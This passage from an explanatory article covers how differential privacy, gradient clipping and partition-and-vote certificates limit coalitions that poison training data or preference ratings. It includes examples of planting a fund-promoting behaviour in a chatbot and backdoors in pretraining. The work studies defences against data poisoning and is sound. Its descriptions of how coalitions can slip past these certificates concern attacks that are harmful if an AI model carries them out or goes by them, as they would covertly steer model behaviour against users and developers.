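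The worst case also requires every false record to contribute a gradient of the full length C, always in the same direction, whenever training samples it. Real records' gradients shrink once the model begins to associate the dash with the chosen skill, because it then makes smaller errors on the altered résumés. The bound has to cover records whose gradients never shrink.

Weak attacks also explain some of the difference. The coalitions in Solanki and colleagues' image tests and in Razmi and colleagues' tests used fixed patterns not designed to overcome clipping. On the clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues' new attack gave lower bounds almost four times as high, on average, as the ordinary backdoor. Their new attack also had a measurable effect on a pretrained CIFAR-10 model with up to eight records, while the ordinary backdoor had none. A coalition that knew the training method might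 therefore need far fewer than 500 images, although nobody has shown this for a useful behaviour.

Clipping can also restrain a coalition without noise. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that a small clipping threshold alone greatly reduced the success of attacks that used very few false records, sometimes just one. Jagielski and colleagues' results for the clothing network, with the usual random start, let us compare the effects of clipping and noise.

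| Noise | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Enough for ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Lowering C from 2 to 0.5 without noise reduced the measured influence by a factor of eight, while adding noise at C = 2 reduced it by only about a third. The privacy budget doesn't reflect this difference, because the noise scales with C and the proved ε depends only on the ratio of noise to C. Two companies could therefore publish the same ε and δ while one gave coalitions several times as much influence as the other.

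But clipping didn't have this effect in every experiment. Jagielski and colleagues also trained a network on 10,000 shopping records, with a higher learning rate and 100 passes over the data instead of 24. Without noise, the measured influence at C = 0.5 was 1.52, even with a random start. Adding noise for ε = 4 reduced it to 0.29. Over a long training run, many small clipped updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change, and noise is then the main protection.

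The protection from clipping also depended on starting training from random parameters. When the clothing network started from the same parameters each time and training added no noise, the auditors could perfectly distinguish poisoned models from honest ones at all three clipping thresholds. Fine-tuning a chatbot normally starts from one fixed base model, so a coalition of raters may have more influence than tests on randomly initialised networks suggest.

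## Can other kinds of proof cover larger coalitions?

The group privacy bound limits the probability of every behaviour a trained model could have. A company that wants to protect particular predictions can use a narrower guarantee called a certificate, a proof that no change to at most R records can alter a given prediction. For some tasks, certificates cover hundreds of records.

Suppose the company from the opening example also trains a classifier to label the chatbot's answers as neutral or promotional. It trains the classifier privately many times on the same data, and for one answer, 95% of the classifiers choose "neutral". The company uses the more common label as its prediction. To flip this prediction, a coalition has to raise the probability of "promotional" from 5% to 50%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing 23 records can raise that probability to at most 49.9%, so the company can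 certify the prediction for R = 23. If 99% of the classifiers had chosen "neutral", R would be 39, and if only 60% had, it would be 2.

With more than two labels, a coalition may be able to move probability from the leading label to the runner-up. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) proved a certificate for this case in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. If the two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and δ = 0, no coalition smaller than ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε) can change the prediction. For probabilities of 95% and 5%, the certificate covers 14 records instead of 23.

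These certificates use the same guarantee as before. Those 23 records may still raise the probability of "promotional" almost tenfold, but they don't change the majority label. A company that trained and used a single classifier would not have this protection.

The company doesn't need clean data to calculate a certificate. If the data it received are within R changes of the honest data, the honest data would have produced the same prediction.

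### A tighter certificate for DP-SGD

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profile contains the same information as the trade-off curve of Dong and colleagues, but a program can combine profiles more easily when training involves several kinds of randomness. The method has four steps:

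1. Separate additions from removals. A coalition that makes R changes might add all R records, remove all R, or do some of each, which gives R + 1 cases.
2. Find the worst-case pair. For each case, the method uses two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the results of one DP-SGD step on the two datasets. Both are mixtures of Gaussians like the one in Ganesh's analysis, except that removed records shift the first distribution and added records shift the second in the opposite direction.
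3. Compose. A program combines the privacy loss over all the training steps and calculates the profile δ(ε) for each case.
4. Check the margin. The prediction is safe if, in every case,

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest value to which the leading label's probability could fall. The second is the lowest possible probability that training produces a model that does not choose the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the leading label stays ahead.

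The paper also corrects an error in an earlier analysis by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023). R clipped gradients can shift the sum of gradients R times as far as one can, but the earlier proof assumed that R records together could shift it no further than one record. The original certificates therefore overstated the protection. The corrected version of their method is sound but overestimates the records' influence, because it treats any batch that contains one of the R records as if it contained all of them. With 50 added records and a sampling rate of 0.256%, about 11.3% of batches contain exactly one of the 50 and only 0.7% contain more. The new method weights each possible number of added records in a batch by its probability.

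The experiments used an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with σ = 3. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the method both classifies correctly and certifies for R changes. The new analysis gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier approach, and certified accuracy fell with more passes over the data.

We can estimate typical certificates from the training settings. For eight passes over CIFAR-10, μ is about 0.048 for one record. If 99% of trained models predict one label and the other 1% all predict a second label, the certificate covers about 48 additions or removals. If the split is 90% to 10%, it covers about 26. Replacing an image counts as two changes, so the certificates cover about 24 and 13 replaced images.

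The same program can include noise added to the test image. The certificate then covers a coalition that alters the training data and also slightly alters the image it wants the model to misclassify.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A company can get certificates without adding noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. Adding or removing a record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

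A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on the record's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by N, and use the remainder to choose the part. If the company instead assigned records to parts in turn as they arrived, inserting one record could move every later record to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model changes only if its part of the data does.

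Suppose N = 100 and the vote is 70 to 30. Each change can switch at most one vote from the winner to the rival, so 20 changes can tie the vote at 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so the certificate covers 20 changes if the order favours the original winner and 19 if it favours the rival. Replacing a record can affect two parts, because the new record may belong in a different part from the old one. The certificate therefore covers 10 replacements in the first case and 9 in the second.

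Splitting the data can also be described as a form of differential privacy, as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out. If the company picked one of the N models at random, R changes could alter the probability of any outcome by at most R/N. For one record, this is a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. This would protect privacy poorly, because with N = 100 there is a 1% chance of releasing a model trained on the small part that contains a given person's record. But as a limit on steering, the guarantee has the advantage that its bound grows only in proportion to R.

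The next table compares the certificates for the same split between two labels, with ties going to the original winner. The last column uses the Gaussian estimate for the CIFAR-10 run above.

| Split | 100 parts | DP-SGD, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 20 | about 10 |
| 90 to 10 | 40 | about 26 |
| 99 to 1 | 49 | about 48 |

Voting gives larger certificates at every split, but the models may agree less often because each learns from only 1% of the data. To show how much this matters, the last column gives the number of changes for which Levine and Feizi could correctly classify and certify at least half of the test images.

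| Dataset | What the coalition can change | Parts | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Whole records | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Whole records | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole records | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole records | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On MNIST, 448 changes is about eight times what the Gaussian estimate gives for DP-SGD, even with a 99-to-1 split. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small parts. With 250 parts, each model trains on about 200 images and classifies only 35% of test images correctly on its own, so the votes are more divided and the certificates cover fewer changes.

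The last two rows assume that the coalition can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general visual features from all 50,000 images without their labels, and needs only a few labels to learn to classify them. Preference learning is similar when the company prepares the prompts and answers itself and raters supply only the labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves the certificates by training several models on each record. The method splits the data into N × d smaller parts and copies each part into d of N × d overlapping training sets. Each model still sees about 1/N of the data, and each record still affects 1/N of the models.

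The gain comes from checking how those particular models vote. Suppose a record affects four models, of which two vote for the winner, one for the rival and one for a third label. If all four end up voting for the rival, the margin falls by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, whereas the original method would have counted 8. On CIFAR-10 with N = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues raised the share of test images they could certify for ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 70%. This took 1,600 models instead of 50.

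These results treat each test image separately, as if the coalition could choose different records to attack each one. A coalition that wants to change many predictions has to use the same records for all of them. Wang and colleagues compared the two cases on CIFAR-10, using the original method with 50 parts and allowing a single change. They could guarantee 67.9% accuracy if the coalition could choose a different record for each image and 68.8% if it had to use the same record for all of them.

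### Certifying against participants

In federated learning, a user-level guarantee gives certificates stated in numbers of participants. Xie and colleagues assume that the server clips each participant's update and adds the noise, so the certificates hold even if dishonest participants modify their software and send updates 50 times as large as they should be. Gboard's published algorithm lacks this protection because the phones clip the updates themselves.

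With a positive δ, the certificate covers any coalition smaller than

(1/(2ε)) × ln((p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)).

In a test with 200 participants, the model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. At ε ≈ 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, it was 97% accurate, and the largest certificates covered about four participants, or 2% of them. A better model couldn't have raised this number at the same privacy budget, since the formula gives 4.5 even when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. This limit of 4.5 is half the group size at which the general (ε, δ) bound becomes vacuous.

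Lowering ε improves the certificates only up to a point, because too much noise makes the trained models disagree more often and narrows the margin between p₁ and p₂. The best ε was about 0.15 for distinguishing aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and about 0.22 for classifying tweets as positive or negative. Certificates also shrank when participants had very different data, which is likely in preference learning.

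To estimate p₁ and p₂, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting. This leaves participants with almost no privacy guarantee, because by simple addition 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630. Some sampling error remains even with 1,000 runs, so to be 99% confident, they lower p₁ and raise p₂ by 4.8 percentage points each. This reduces the largest possible certificate in the zeros-and-ones test from four participants to two.

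### Open-ended text has no single label

A chatbot can recommend the fund in many different ways, so a vote on whole answers would rarely produce a majority. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, and all of them continue from the winning token. If a coalition can change one token, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply, because the models would be continuing a different text.

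A stability certificate guarantees that the coalition can't change the text at all. A validity certificate guarantees only that it can't produce a particular harmful text, which is often easier to prove. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 9 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I", 4 for "Unfortunately" and 1 for "Sure". Changing two votes is enough to put "I" ahead of "Sorry". Making "Sure" win takes five changes, because it has to overtake both "Sorry" and "I". Moving four votes from "Sorry" and one from "I" leaves those words with 5 each and gives "Sure" 6.

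Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference learning. They divided a public set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers into 20 parts and used direct preference optimisation on three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models for a simple vote.

| Changes | First token can't change | Average stable length | First token can't become the harmful one | Average length before the harmful text can continue |
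|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% of prompts | 6 tokens | 100% of prompts | 20–25 tokens |
| 5 | 45–70% | 1–2 | 96–99% | 18–22 |
| 9 | 10–46% | under 1 | 26–55% | 8–9 |

A second vote between the two leading tokens raised the stable length to about 8 tokens for one change. Certificates also improved when the same changes had to work on 100 prompts at once. In that setting, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee for nine changes that at least 92% of first tokens would not become the harmful token.

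Validity requires a list of forbidden texts, and a coalition that can't make the model produce one sentence praising the fund may be able to make it produce another. The group privacy bound avoids this problem because its set S can contain every model that recommends the fund in any words.

Choosing a tool is closer to ordinary classification. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part to pick the right software tool for a request. The models' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, the certificate showed that a successful attack would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel would remove the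 delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certified minimum fell to 163 changes.

Reward models also suit this approach, because deciding which of two answers scores higher involves only two labels. A company could train a reward model on each part of its ratings and certify the vote on any pair of answers. But this wouldn't certify the chatbot, which learns from a huge number of scores. A coalition that flips a few close ones could affect everything the chatbot learns afterwards.

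*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the need for a single label in another way. For agents that learn from recorded behaviour, it certifies individual actions and also proves a lower limit on the total reward an agent can expect after an attack. That limit would reveal little about a narrow behaviour such as recommending one fund, which might hardly affect expected reward.

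### A coalition in every part

With N parts, a certificate can cover at most about N/2 changes, because a coalition with one record in just over half the parts might control the majority. To cover a share s of n records, a company therefore needs at least 2sn parts. Each part then contains at most 1/(2s) records, however large the dataset. The limit is 50 records per part for a coalition of 1% and 5 for a coalition of 10%.

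To cover 300 friends of the fund among its 10,000 raters, the company would need to split the ratings into at least 600 parts of about 17 each, and the 600 models trained on them would have to agree almost unanimously. If each person rates many answers, the company can put all of one person's ratings in the same part, so that the certificate's bound is on the number of people rather than ratings.

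A coalition can produce a wide margin itself, so a wide margin isn't evidence that the data are honest. If 1,000 colluders were spread over 100 parts and caused 95 of the models to recommend the fund, the company would certify the coalition's own answer against about 45 changes. The certificate would be correct, since changing 45 records wouldn't reverse the vote, but the company would be wrong to assume that the coalition had at most 45 members.

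Voting may still help against coalitions too large for any certificate. Ghitu and Wicker also altered 10% of the comparisons to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The vote among 20 models reduced the attack's success relative to a single model in all 24 cases, in one of them from 48.9% to 5.7%. This may be partly because each of the 20 models was trained on only a twentieth as many altered comparisons as the single model, although the altered share was the same.

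The models in these language experiments all start from the same base model, which helps them agree after seeing only a few examples each. But a coalition that influenced the base model could sway every vote at once, and the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. To certify pretraining against the 250 documents that were enough to plant a behaviour in earlier experiments, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models, each on a five-hundredth of the text.
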